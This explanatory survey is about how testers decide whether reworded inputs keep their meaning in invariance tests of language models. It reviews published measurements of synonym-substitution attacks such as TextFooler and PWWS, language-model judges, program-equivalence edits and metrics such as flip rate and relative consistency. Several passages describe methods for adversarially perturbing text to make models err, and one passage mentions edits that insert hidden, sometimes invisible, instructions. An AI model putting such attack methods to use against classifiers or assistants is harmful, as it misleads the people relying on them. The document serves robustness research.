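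4. If synonyms are interchangeable, both reports are true or both are false.
5. But someone who has met Nina may well doubt that everyone who believes the one thing believes the other. The original report is then true and the altered report is false.
6. So either "Greeks" and "Hellenes" are not synonyms, or synonyms are not always interchangeable.

The puzzle needs a doubt about a belief because a defender of synonymy can answer the simpler case. The defender can say that Nina does believe that all Greeks are Hellenes, because this is the same as believing that all Greeks are Greeks, and that she just doesn't recognise the belief in other words. Even if this is right, another person can doubt that Nina believes that all Greeks are Hellenes, and that is enough to make the altered report false.

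Mates noted that his argument does not depend on Carnap's definition and applies to any adequate account of synonymy. Putnam concluded in 1954 that if we take the argument seriously, no two different terms are synonyms, not even "Greek" and "Hellene".

Rattan and Durand avoid this conclusion by distinguishing several levels of meaning. Following Gottlob Frege, they hold that a word has a sense, which is a way of thinking about what the word refers to. They argue that a report about someone's belief concerns the ordinary senses of the words, while a report about a doubt about a belief concerns ways of thinking about those senses. "Greeks" and "Hellenes" can share their ordinary sense and still differ at the higher level. Two words are weakly synonymous if they match at the first level, and synonymous in the strongest way only if they match at every level. The puzzle can arise even if everyone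 understands both words perfectly, as long as someone wrongly suspects that another person doesn't.

Putnam disagrees with Rattan and Durand about synonymy, but all three agree that replacing a word with a synonym can turn a true report of what someone believes or doubts into a false one. A program that rewords texts by replacing synonyms should therefore leave quotations and such reports unchanged.

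### No two texts are equivalent for every task

We can reach a similar conclusion by a shorter argument, without any theory of belief. Let O_T(x) be the correct answer for the text x in a task T, and call x and x′ equivalent for T if O_T(x) = O_T(x′). Two different texts either differ in length or have different characters at some position. In the first case, their correct answers differ for the task of giving the text's length, and in the second, for the task of naming the character at that position. So no two different texts are equivalent for every task.

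Two wordings with the same meaning can require different answers on some tasks, and which tasks those are depends on the pair. "Largest" and "biggest" both have seven letters, so counting letters gives the same answer for both, but "largest" has one g and "biggest" has two. Other pairs differ in when someone could have written them. Morris and colleagues change Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" so that it begins "Am I gonna". They treat the meaning as unchanged but date the first recorded use of "gonna" to 1806, long after Shakespeare's death.

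Serbian offers an unusually clean case of changing a text's form without changing its meaning, because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used a fixed rule to convert 300 Cyrillic sentences to Latin letters. The conversion keeps the language, words and meaning the same, but it changes the answer to a question about which alphabet the text uses. It can also change the number of characters, since the word for love has five in Cyrillic ("љубав") and six in Latin ("ljubav").

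Karne also compared the internal features, or patterns of activity, that the two versions activated in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. On average, 73% of the features active for at least one version were active for both, compared with 63% for English sentences and their paraphrases. So even a change that preserves meaning exactly altered the model's internal state, although this need not affect its answers.

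Invariance tests are still possible under this argument, because a complete prompt contains its own task, and two complete prompts can have the same correct answer. For example, "What is the largest number in 3, 9, 4?" and "What is the biggest number in 3, 9, 4?" both have the answer 9. Swapping one for the other changes the correct answer only if we quote them inside a longer prompt that asks about their letters. That longer prompt is a context in Quine's sense, so being equivalent for every task is much the same as being interchangeable in every context. The argument does rule out a list of synonyms that a tester can safely swap in any prompt.

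### Should only tasks about content count?

One natural response is to exclude tasks like counting letters because they have nothing to do with meaning. Quine similarly sets aside differences in "psychological associations or poetic quality" and considers only what he calls cognitive synonymy, though he says he can't yet say exactly what this is.

The reply has the same problem. Suppose a task is about content if its correct answer stays the same whenever the meaning does. We then need to know what counts as the same meaning before we can decide which tasks are about content, so we can't use those tasks to define sameness of meaning.

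We could instead go by clear cases, excluding questions about letters, alphabets and dates and including arithmetic and questions about facts. Tone is harder to classify. "Thrifty" and "stingy" may describe the same spending habits, but one is praise and the other is criticism. They could count as equivalent in a task that is only about how much someone spends, but not in sentiment analysis. Belief reports are even harder for this approach, because a question about what Nina doubts is clearly about content, yet replacing a word with a synonym can still change the answer.

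The reply works if the tester names the tasks. Two texts are then equivalent if they have the same correct answer for every task on the list. This is an equivalence relation, and adding a task can split its classes but never merge them. "The ticket costs 20 dollars" and "The ticket costs only 20 dollars" are equivalent if the only task is to give the price. They are no longer equivalent if we add the task of saying whether the writer finds the ticket cheap.

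Quine similarly allows that two definitions of a term can be interchangeable in the contexts that matter for a given purpose and differ elsewhere. He also remarks that for most purposes, applying to the same things is "the nearest approximation to synonymy we need care about".

### Meaning and answer: the four combinations

As Wang and colleagues point out, an edit that changes the meaning may keep the correct label or change it. The same is true of edits that keep the meaning.

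Two edits to Shakespeare's line, each used with two tasks, produce all four combinations. One task is to name the season in the line, and the other is to say whether someone could have written the line in 1600.

| | Correct answer stays the same | Correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna"; name the season | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna"; could it date from 1600? Also: "why" becomes "wherefore"; is the passage in Modern or Early Modern English? |
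| Meaning changed | "summer's" becomes "winter's"; could it date from 1600? | "summer's" becomes "winter's"; name the season |

"Am I gonna" and "Shall I" may differ slightly in meaning, because a speaker uses the first to ask for a prediction and the second to weigh a choice. It is hard to find a rewording of a whole sentence that nobody could object to. The "wherefore" example is safer because it replaces only one word with an old synonym.

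Hiremath and Hiremath write that their definition rules out edits that change the correct label. But using the word "wherefore" can change the label even when every interpretation remains as likely as before.

How often each combination occurs depends on the task. If a task is about content in the sense above, an edit that keeps the meaning cannot change the answer. Edits that change the meaning but not the answer are common when a task has only a few possible answers. For example, a review that praises the actors can be edited to praise the music instead and still be positive. Such edits are rare in translation, because almost any change in meaning requires a different translation.

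### Why "similar enough" is not enough

In practice, testers often accept a rewording if it is close enough to the original. The trouble is that small differences add up. Suppose a program labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the tester accepts any edit that changes the strength of the verdict only slightly. "The film was superb" can then change one step at a time:

superb → excellent → very good → good → fairly good → all right → so-so → mediocre → poor → bad → awful

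Each of the eleven reviews, x₀ to x₁₀, is close to the next, but the first is very positive and the last is very negative. If the program f is invariant at every link, then f(x₀) = f(x₁), f(x₁) = f(x₂), and so on up to f(x₉) = f(x₁₀), so f(x₀) = f(x₁₀). The program therefore gives the "superb" review and the "awful" review the same label, and gets at least one of them wrong.

Even a program that always gives the correct label would fail the test. The correct label has to change from positive to negative somewhere along the chain, perhaps between "all right" and "so-so", and the test counts that change as an error. This happens in any task where a chain of acceptable edits connects two texts with different correct answers.

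An ambiguous word can make a chain of rewordings much shorter. "It was a hard case" can mean that a lawyer's case was difficult or that a violin case was rigid. If a tester accepts a synonym that fits either reading, two rewordings can turn "It was a difficult case" into "It was a hard case" and then into "It was a rigid case."

The word "approximately" in Hiremath and Hiremath's definition allows the same thing to happen. Suppose a text has two possible readings, and the tester accepts an edit if it shifts their probabilities by a total variation distance of at most 0.1. A chain of eleven texts can lower the probability of one reading from 100% to 90%, then to 80%, and so on down to 0%. Every edit is within the limit, but the distance between the first and last texts is 1, the largest possible. A limit of 0.01 would only lengthen the chain from ten edits to 100.

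The drift comes from accepting small differences in meaning, not from vagueness itself. Quine notes that synonyms may be vague as long as they are vague in the same way. If every link preserved the meaning exactly, including its vagueness, the meaning could not drift.

A tester can limit this by comparing each rewording with the original text instead of with the previous rewording. A tester who starts from "superb" would then stop well before "awful". This works for a single starting text, but if the test set also contains "good", "all right" and "so-so" as starting texts, each with its own set of acceptable rewordings, those sets overlap and again link "superb" to "awful".

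Another option is to divide the reviews into classes with fixed boundaries, for example by counting everything from "superb" to "all right" as equivalent. This gives an equivalence relation, but it puts "all right" and "so-so" in different classes even though they differ no more than other neighbours do. Any division into two or more classes separates some pair of neighbours.

If the program returns a score, the tester can require that small edits change it only slightly. Over a chain of ten small edits from "superb" to "awful", for example, the probability of "positive" could fall from 100% to 0% by ten percentage points per edit. But if the program has to choose a label, the label must switch at some edit, and someone has to judge whether it switched in the right place.

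## How equivalence is checked, and how often the check fails

After choosing a definition of sameness, a tester still has to apply it to thousands of pairs of texts. Any practical check can make two kinds of error. If it accepts a rewording that changes the meaning, a model that rightly changes its answer will fail the invariance test. If it rejects a valid rewording, the test gets smaller and may lose its most informative cases. Precision is the share of accepted rewordings that are valid, and recall is the share of valid rewordings that the check accepts.

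### Synonym lists

WordNet, a database of English words, lists a separate set of synonyms for each sense of a word. To preserve meaning, a program that takes replacements from these sets has to pick the set for the right sense. In the review "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" for that sense. "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, for which WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate", so a program that ignores senses can produce "I highly urge it."

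Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, studied PWWS, an attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. They examined 4,140 news texts on which the attack had succeeded, in which it had replaced 26,600 words. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the word's sense in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

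The 20.2% comes from successful attacks, which probably contain more bad replacements than a random sample of WordNet synonyms would. An attack keeps replacing words until the prediction changes, and a replacement that changes the meaning is more likely to change the prediction. Chiang and Lee also used a program to identify each word's sense, and its mistakes can put a good replacement in the wrong group. On the other hand, they note that even a synonym for the right sense may not fit the words around it.

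### Word-vector thresholds

Other attacks, like the one by Alzantot and colleagues, choose replacements that lie close to the original word in a word embedding. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two words' vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. TextFooler, a widely used attack, chooses from a word's 50 nearest neighbours and requires a similarity of at least 0.5.

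Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced and looked up each word's 30 nearest neighbours in the embedding. On average, the 30 included 0.22 synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 for another sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were neither synonyms nor antonyms in WordNet. Nobody rated these, so some may be acceptable, but the examples that Chiang and Lee print are mostly unrelated words.

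Some attacks instead use BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence. Its top 30 suggestions for a blanked-out word contained even fewer synonyms for the right sense, 0.08 on average, and sometimes contained antonyms. This is unsurprising because "good" and "bad" both fit in "The film was ___."

Chiang and Lee then tested whether a similarity threshold can separate synonyms for the right sense from other replacements. They scored the separation from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 against antonyms, because the makers of this embedding had moved antonyms apart, but only 0.63 against synonyms for the wrong sense. The embedding has one vector per word, so "urge" is equally close to "recommend" in a film review and in travel advice, and no threshold can separate the two cases.

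The score for telling synonyms from other forms of the same word was 0.43, worse than guessing. "Recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is, so a stricter threshold favours ungrammatical edits over good ones. A grammar checker should remove the ungrammatical edits, but LanguageTool missed most of them when Chiang and Lee tested it. They put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, and LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors.

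### Sentence-similarity scores

A sentence encoder turns a whole passage into one vector, so that vector depends on context, unlike a word vector. The tester accepts a rewording if its vector is similar enough to the original's.

Chiang and Lee tested a popular encoder by replacing one to ten words in each news text and comparing passages of up to 15 words around the replacements. Even when ten words were replaced with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Attacks often accept a rewording as equivalent if its similarity reaches a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. The two versions still shared most of their words, and the encoder gave them similar vectors whether or not the meaning had changed.

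Human ratings confirm that a high score is not enough. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers single replacements from four attacks, with a few words of context. The workers rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

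| Attack | Where replacements come from | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest words in an embedding | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | None | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's suggestions | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's suggestions | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest similarity threshold and the lowest ratings. Its replacements fit the sentence but did not necessarily preserve its meaning. Workers gave the PWWS replacements an average rating of 3.83 when they saw only the two words, and 2.70 when they also saw the context. We would expect this drop if many of the replacements were synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word.

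Across all four attacks, Hauser and colleagues found that replacements with higher word or sentence similarity scores were more likely to be valid. A similarity threshold can therefore improve a collection of rewordings on average, even if it is not a reliable test of any single rewording.

### Human ratings

People can judge meaning directly, but their answers depend on what they are asked. Morris and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had often asked people how similar two texts were. Two texts that differ in one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed a review's description of a film from "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". A rater could reasonably call the two versions very similar and still say that they differ in meaning.

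Amazon's crowdsourcing site offers a ready-made form that asks for ratings from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Long documents make the problem worse. Hauser and colleagues suspect that workers who compare two of them do not look for the few words that differ, and therefore recommend showing the passage that changed.

Morris and colleagues highlighted the changes and asked people to rate whether they preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed that an edit should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28. One edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

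Most of the edits made by Alzantot and colleagues' film-review attack kept the correct label, but raters did not agree on average that the edits kept the meaning, giving them a mean score of only 2.70.

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar check. The average rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three sets of reviews. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

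Most of BERT's apparent weakness therefore disappeared once the edits had to meet a standard close to human judgement. The grammar check contributed little to this change, since removing it raised the success rate by less than two percentage points. Removing the word-similarity threshold brought the rate back up to between 53% and 87%.

The drop does not show exactly how many of the original successes were invalid. As Hauser and colleagues point out, the stricter thresholds also exclude replacements that people would accept, so they probably removed some real failures of the model too. Individual edits can also change the meaning even when the average rating is 4.

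Looser checks can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than the older attack by Alzantot and colleagues because it accepted worse rewordings. When Morris and colleagues held both attacks to the same constraints, the older attack's search method was more successful.

Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of valid attacks without choosing new thresholds. An attack usually replaces several words, and they counted it as valid only if every replacement was valid. They found that 24% of TextFooler's replacements were valid. If replacements are independent, an attack that replaces two words has a 0.24² ≈ 5.8% chance of being valid, and one that replaces three has a 0.24³ ≈ 1.4% chance. Averaging over the number of words each attack replaced, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's were valid.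 Their finding that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

The calculation assumes independence. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too high, partly because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes, even if each change is fine alone. But valid replacements may cluster in texts that are easy to reword, which would make the estimate too low. Even in the extreme case, where 24% of the texts contain only valid replacements and the others contain none, only 24% of the attacks would be valid.

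### How valid are machine-written rewordings?

Language models have largely replaced synonym lists for producing rewordings, and they write much more natural sentences. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people judge 4,452 rewordings by two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The original texts were short descriptions of situations from a benchmark for social bias. A valid rewording had to preserve the meaning, sound natural and make only the requested type of change, so the validity rates below can be lower than the rates at which meaning was preserved.

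| Requested change | Example | Valid: GPT-4o | Valid: DeepSeek | Rejected over meaning: GPT-4o | Rejected over meaning: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | "I got your email" → "I have received your email" | 92% | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| Prepositions | "Results of the competition" → "Results for the competition" | 82% | 65% | 2% | 2% |
| Synonyms | "Google bought YouTube" → "Google acquired YouTube" | 77% | 62% | 9% | 20% |
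| African American English | "They are walking too fast" → "They walking too fast" | 72% | 76% | 0% | 1% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | "Pat loves Chris" → "Chris is loved by Pat" | 33% | 39% | 21% | 11% |

The last two columns combine the published share of rewordings that were invalid with the published share of errors that the annotators attributed to meaning. The values in these columns may be too low, because the annotators gave only one reason per error, and a rewording they rejected for another reason may also have changed the meaning.

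Most attempts to switch a sentence between active and passive failed, although this looks like the safest edit in the table because grammar determines what the result should be. Usually the model left the voice unchanged or changed something else as well. In one case, "trying out" for a football team became "auditioning" for it. When asked for synonyms, the models followed the instruction but often chose words that sounded odd or meant something else.

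The annotators also disagreed most about synonyms. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is full agreement, was at least 0.75 for prepositions and formal style but only 0.16 to 0.23 for synonyms. For example, one annotator accepted changing "had both missed a lot of work" to "had both avoided a lot of work", and another rejected it. A third person settled such cases, but with so little agreement, another panel could have produced quite different validity rates for synonyms. The rates for African American English are uncertain too, because none of the annotators was an expert in that dialect.

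Chataigner and colleagues also built an automatic filter from a sentence-similarity threshold, a test for unnatural wording and a rule for each type of change. They tuned its thresholds on the human judgements. Its precision was only 43% for changes of voice, so most of the rewordings it accepted in that category were invalid. Its precision for synonyms was 67%, about the same as if it had accepted every rewording.

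### Entailment in both directions

Another method checks whether each text follows from the other. A classifier takes two sentences in order and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. The tester runs the classifier in both orders and accepts the rewording only if the label is "follows" both times.

The second run detects missing information. "The film was dull" follows from "The film was long and dull", but not the other way round. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that one text contains more information than the other.

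Even a perfect classifier of this kind would accept some unsuitable rewordings, because it may use background knowledge. "Ana lives in Paris" and "Ana lives in the capital of France" follow from each other for anyone who knows that Paris is the capital. But if the next question asks for the capital of France, only the second sentence reveals the answer to a reader who has already been told that Ana lives in Paris. The method can also miss differences in tone, such as that between "thrifty" and "stingy". It does not apply directly to questions or instructions, because they are neither true nor false. The tester has to turn them into statements first, and that rewording may also go wrong.

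Real classifiers also make mistakes, including failures of invariance. Morris and colleagues attacked BERT on five datasets, two of which were about entailment. Even with the stricter thresholds, the attack succeeded in 7% of attempts on one entailment dataset and about 15% on the other. A tester who used such a classifier to select rewordings for an invariance test would be relying on a model that can fail the same test.

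### Language models as judges

A tester can also ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. This is the most flexible method, because the prompt can contain any definition of sameness and the texts can be questions as well as statements. But the verdict depends on the model and the prompt.

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) compared two such judges with human labels for 310 pairs. The pairs came from attacks that reword a description of something in a picture until an image model marks the wrong area. Without additional filters, the judges' precision ranged from 0.48 to 0.63, depending on the model and the prompt.

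The published rates imply that people had accepted about 111 of the 310 pairs. With the simplest prompt, the judge Qwen3-32B accepted 107 of these, but it also accepted about 116 of the 199 pairs that people had rejected, which made up more than half of all the pairs it accepted. One attack replaced "the sauce" with a riddle about a component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. The researchers report that language models often accept such rewordings, although a reader may not be able to tell whether the riddle refers to sauce, oil or dressing.

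These figures understate how well the judges recognise meaning. Zinkovich and colleagues also counted a rewording as invalid if it changed capital letters or the final punctuation mark, which rarely affects meaning. The pairs also came from attacks, so they were harder to judge than ordinary rewordings. Filters for punctuation and low sentence similarity raised precision to 0.60–0.80, but also made the judges miss more valid rewordings.

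### Why one study found 99.8% and another 67%

Two studies from 2026 used language models to judge edits that were supposed to preserve meaning. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that 99.8% of the cases they judged were acceptable. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, found that on average only 67% of edits of the intended kind kept the meaning. (Perturber is an IBM tool that applies any of 68 edits to a text.)

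Romanou and colleagues call an edit semantics-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to find it. They asked GPT-5 to apply this test to 100 pairs for each combination of six benchmarks and four edits: typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 rejected 5 of the 2,400 pairs. In these, a small edit had damaged an important expression, for example by splitting "greater than" or by deleting an "of" that linked two quantities.

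The 99.8% may be too high even by this definition. Three experts labelled 35 pairs for each combination, 840 in total, and their labels agreed with GPT-5's on 94% of them. The other 6% is about 50 pairs, but GPT-5 rejected only five pairs in the whole study. If the experts' pairs were among the 2,400, nearly all the disagreements must be pairs that GPT-5 accepted and the experts rejected. By the experts' standard, the rate would then be closer to 94%.

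The figure also excludes rewritten sentences. Romanou and colleagues had people rate the quality of their paraphrases separately, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and automatically judged them.

Tran used a stricter criterion, with Llama 3.3 70B judging whether two texts had the same meaning, whatever the task. For comparison, the model also judged edits that deliberately change the content, for example by adding hidden instructions. It labelled 15% of these as equivalent, so it did not simply accept everything. But the 15% is not a clean error rate, because some of the hidden instructions consist of invisible characters, and a person who saw only the visible text would also call the two versions the same.

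Part of the gap between 99.8% and 67% comes from the definitions. Suppose an edit adds a sentence before "What is the capital of France?" about how eager the writer is to know. The answer is still Paris, so the edit passes the first test. But the edit also adds information about the writer, so it can fail the second. Tran reports a low score for edits that add an emotional appeal or a persona, and considers the judge's verdict reasonable.

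Another part comes from the choice of edits. Tran's average includes text with digits in place of letters, text with some vowels removed, and rewritten specifications for structured data. The last group scored low, but only one or two of the test inputs contained such data. Changes to layout, to conventions such as quotation marks, and to the spaces around a text all scored 100%.

Tran's group of word-level edits is the closest match to the four edits in Brittlebench and includes versions of all four. It scored 74%. Comparing Brittlebench with this group alone reduces the gap from about 33 percentage points to about 26, so the unusual edits explain only a small part of it. The remaining 26 points reflect both the different definitions and other differences between the studies. They used different judges and texts, and Tran's word-level group also contains other edits, such as replacing words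 with synonyms. Isolating the effect of the definition would require asking the same judge both questions about the same pairs.

Tran's percentages are also imprecise because the test used only six inputs, so the 15 word-level edits could produce at most 90 pairs. Tran describes the results as a demonstration that the method works, not as a validated ranking of edits, and reports no human ratings with them.

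The judge also accepted at least one rewrite that changes the meaning. In an example in the main text, it accepted a question beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France". The printed rewrite is cut off there, but a question asking for a reason cannot be equivalent to one asking for a city's name.

The appendix lists twelve edits that the judge accepted and that made a model's correct answer wrong. They are typing errors, stretched letters, extra spaces and cases where "of" became "off", as in "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" None of them changes the question's meaning. The edits support Tran's claim that harmless edits can change a model's answers, but twelve selected examples cannot show how often the judge is right.

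Romanou and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between their original and edited texts, and treat it as further evidence that the edits preserved the meaning. They used a newer encoder than Chiang and Lee did, but a high average is weak evidence unless that encoder reliably gives low scores to small edits that change the meaning.

### Where equivalence is exact: logic and programs

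In formal languages, equivalence does not depend on anyone's judgement. Two formulas of propositional logic, which combines simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", are equivalent if they have the same truth value in every case. A program can check this by listing the cases. There are four cases for "not (A and B)" and "(not A) or (not B)", and the formulas agree in all of them. The number of cases doubles with each additional statement, so 30 statements produce more than a billion cases. Even so, the check always ends with a correct answer.

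No method can decide equivalence in every case once formulas can also contain "for all" and "there is". A systematic search for a proof will eventually find one if two such formulas are equivalent, but it may go on forever if they are not.

Programs have an exact definition of equivalence too. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test AI agents that repair software. An edit to a program preserves its semantics if, for every input, the new version returns the same value or raises the same error, has the same effects on the outside world, and halts if and only if the old version does.

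Some edits provably meet this definition. Suppose a program stores a value in a local variable called "best", and we rename the variable to "top" everywhere. At every step, the new program holds the same value under "top" that the old one held under "best", so it takes the same branches and returns the same result. The proof requires that the program has no other variable called "top" and that it never reads the names of its own variables, which some languages allow.

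Other edits preserve meaning only under stronger conditions. Swapping the two sides of a plus sign gives the same result for whole numbers, but in Python it changes the result of "data" + "base" from "database" to "basedata".

No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. For any program P that needs no input, we can write a second program Q that runs P, discards P's output and returns 0. Q is equivalent to a program that returns 0 immediately exactly when P halts. A general test for equivalence could therefore determine whether any given program halts, and it has been clear since Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no program can do this.

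This result rules out a method that works for all programs, but not proofs about particular edits such as renaming. If a program always halts and accepts few enough inputs, a tester can also try them all.

For large programs, researchers usually run tests instead. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of 14 edits wherever possible in three open-source projects and then ran the projects' own tests, nearly 43,000 in total. Every test gave the same result as before. They point out that this does not prove equivalence, because the tests cover only some of what the programs can do.

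Two programs that return the largest number in a list show how this can go wrong:

```python
def largest_a(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best

def largest_b(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Both programs return 9 for the list 3, 9, 4, and 8 for the list 3, 8, 4. They agree on every list that contains a positive number, so no number of tests on such lists can show a difference between them. But for the list −3, −9, −4, the first program returns 0, which is not on the list, and the second correctly returns −3. For an empty list, the first returns 0 and the second stops with an error.

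Mahmud and colleagues combine three types of edit in each altered version without running all the tests again. They justify this by arguing that, unlike a chain of similar texts, a chain of exactly equivalent programs cannot drift from the original. The argument is correct for edits that preserve behaviour in every program. But the tests showed only that each type of edit left the results unchanged when the researchers applied it alone to the original code, so an unexpected interaction between edits could go unnoticed.

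Readers can interpret two programs differently even when the programs are provably equivalent. If we rename "best" to "worst" in the second program and call the function "smallest", it still returns the largest number, but a person who skims the code will probably misunderstand it, and so may a language model. The two versions are equivalent if the task is to predict the output, but not if it is to say what the author apparently intended.

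Mahmud and colleagues deliberately use this difference. Their renaming edit replaces the names of local variables with synonyms, so it keeps most of the information. Another edit adds a method that the program never runs and gives it the name of a method mentioned in the fault description. The program's behaviour and the tests for a successful repair stay the same, but an agent that searches the code for the name also finds the decoy. When a version contained too many decoys, the agents frequently detected the tampering and restored the original files, so the researchers limited how many files could contain decoys.

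## Scoring pairs of inputs and reading the result

Suppose a tester rewords 100 questions without changing their correct answers, and a model answers both versions of each question. Every pair has one of five results:

| Original question | Reworded question | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 75 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer | 9 |
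| Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer | 4 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the model's two answers differ, here 7 + 5 + 4 = 16%. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the edited ones, here 82% − 80% = 2 percentage points. Joint consistency is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly, here 75%.

A tester can compute the flip rate without knowing any correct answers, but needs them for the other two measures. The flip rate should be low if the edits keep the correct answer and high if they change it, while joint consistency should be high in both cases. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, use joint consistency for groups of any size. They point out that such groups can show a model is wrong about texts close to the original, but can't confirm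 that it is right about all of them, because nobody can label every similar text.

Some studies count flips differently. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Applying that rule to the table would lower the flip rate from 16% to 12%. The paper reports that including these changes would raise its multiple-choice figures by about 20–40%.

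The score also depends on how many versions of each input are compared. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reorders the options of multiple-choice questions and counts a question as flipped if the model's choice differs between any two orderings. For the models tested with all 24 orderings of four options, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for a set of four orderings.

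Strict grading can also make a model look unstable, for example if a program accepts "9" but not "nine". *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models with 12 prompt templates. The models' scores varied much less between templates when a language model judged the answers than under simpler methods such as rigid answer matching.

### Opposite flips cancel in the accuracy drop

The accuracy drop in the table is 2 points because the model lost seven right answers and gained five. The drop cannot be larger than the flip rate, but it can be much smaller.

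Tran describes a test of several models on 1,172 science questions. One edit, which swapped easily confused words such as "of" and "off", changed about 50 of each model's answers but barely changed any model's accuracy. The mean drop was 0.85 percentage points, or about 10 questions. If all 50 changes were between right and wrong answers, a typical model lost about 30 right answers and gained about 20.

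Many wrong answers become right even though a multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones. Dutta and colleagues found an explanation when they compared models with compressed versions of themselves, which store numbers less precisely. The models tended to be less confident in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changed those more easily. Compressing Llama 2 70B, for example, changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Across six compression methods, up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong, though accuracy changed by at most about 2 points.

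Suppose a model with these rates starts at 60% accuracy on questions with four options. Its right answers become wrong on 0.60 × 5.0% = 3.0% of the questions. Its wrong answers change on 0.40 × 13.2% ≈ 5.3% of the questions, and if a third of these become right by chance, it gains 1.8%. Accuracy then drops by only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that changed wrong answers usually become right more often than chance would predict, which makes the drop even smaller.

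The same mechanism probably applies to other harmless edits. Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options changed answers mostly on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, less accurate models changed their answers more often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. A difference in flip rate between two models may therefore mostly reflect a difference in accuracy.

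However, a lower flip rate is not necessarily an improvement. Ok and colleagues tested a method that combines a model's probabilities for an ordering and its reverse. The method cut the flip rate by about a third and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer every time rose by 6.2 points.

### How consistent is a model, given its accuracy?

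Joint consistency also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model answers 160 of the 200 questions in a 100-pair test correctly, or 80%. If its 40 errors fall in 40 different pairs, joint consistency is 60%. If they fall two to a pair, only 20 pairs contain errors and joint consistency is 80%. If errors on the two questions in a pair are independent, joint consistency is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) propose relative consistency, a measure of where a model falls in this range. They consider every way a model could get the same number of questions right and treat these ways as equally likely. Relative consistency is the share of them in which joint consistency is no higher than the model's own.

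Let n be the number of pairs, a the number of right answers, and c the number of pairs with two right answers. Writing C(n, c) for the number of ways to choose c things out of n, the probability of exactly c consistent pairs is

C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

The first factor counts the ways to choose the consistent pairs. These use up 2c of the right answers, and the second factor counts the ways to spread the remaining a − 2c over other pairs, one to a pair. The power of two is there because either question in such a pair can be the one answered correctly. The denominator counts all the ways to get a questions right. Adding up the probabilities for every value up to the model's own gives its relative consistency. For 100 pairs at 80% accuracy, the formula gives:

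| Joint consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|
| 62% | 19% |
| 64% | 65% |
| 66% | 94% |
| 68% | 99.7% |

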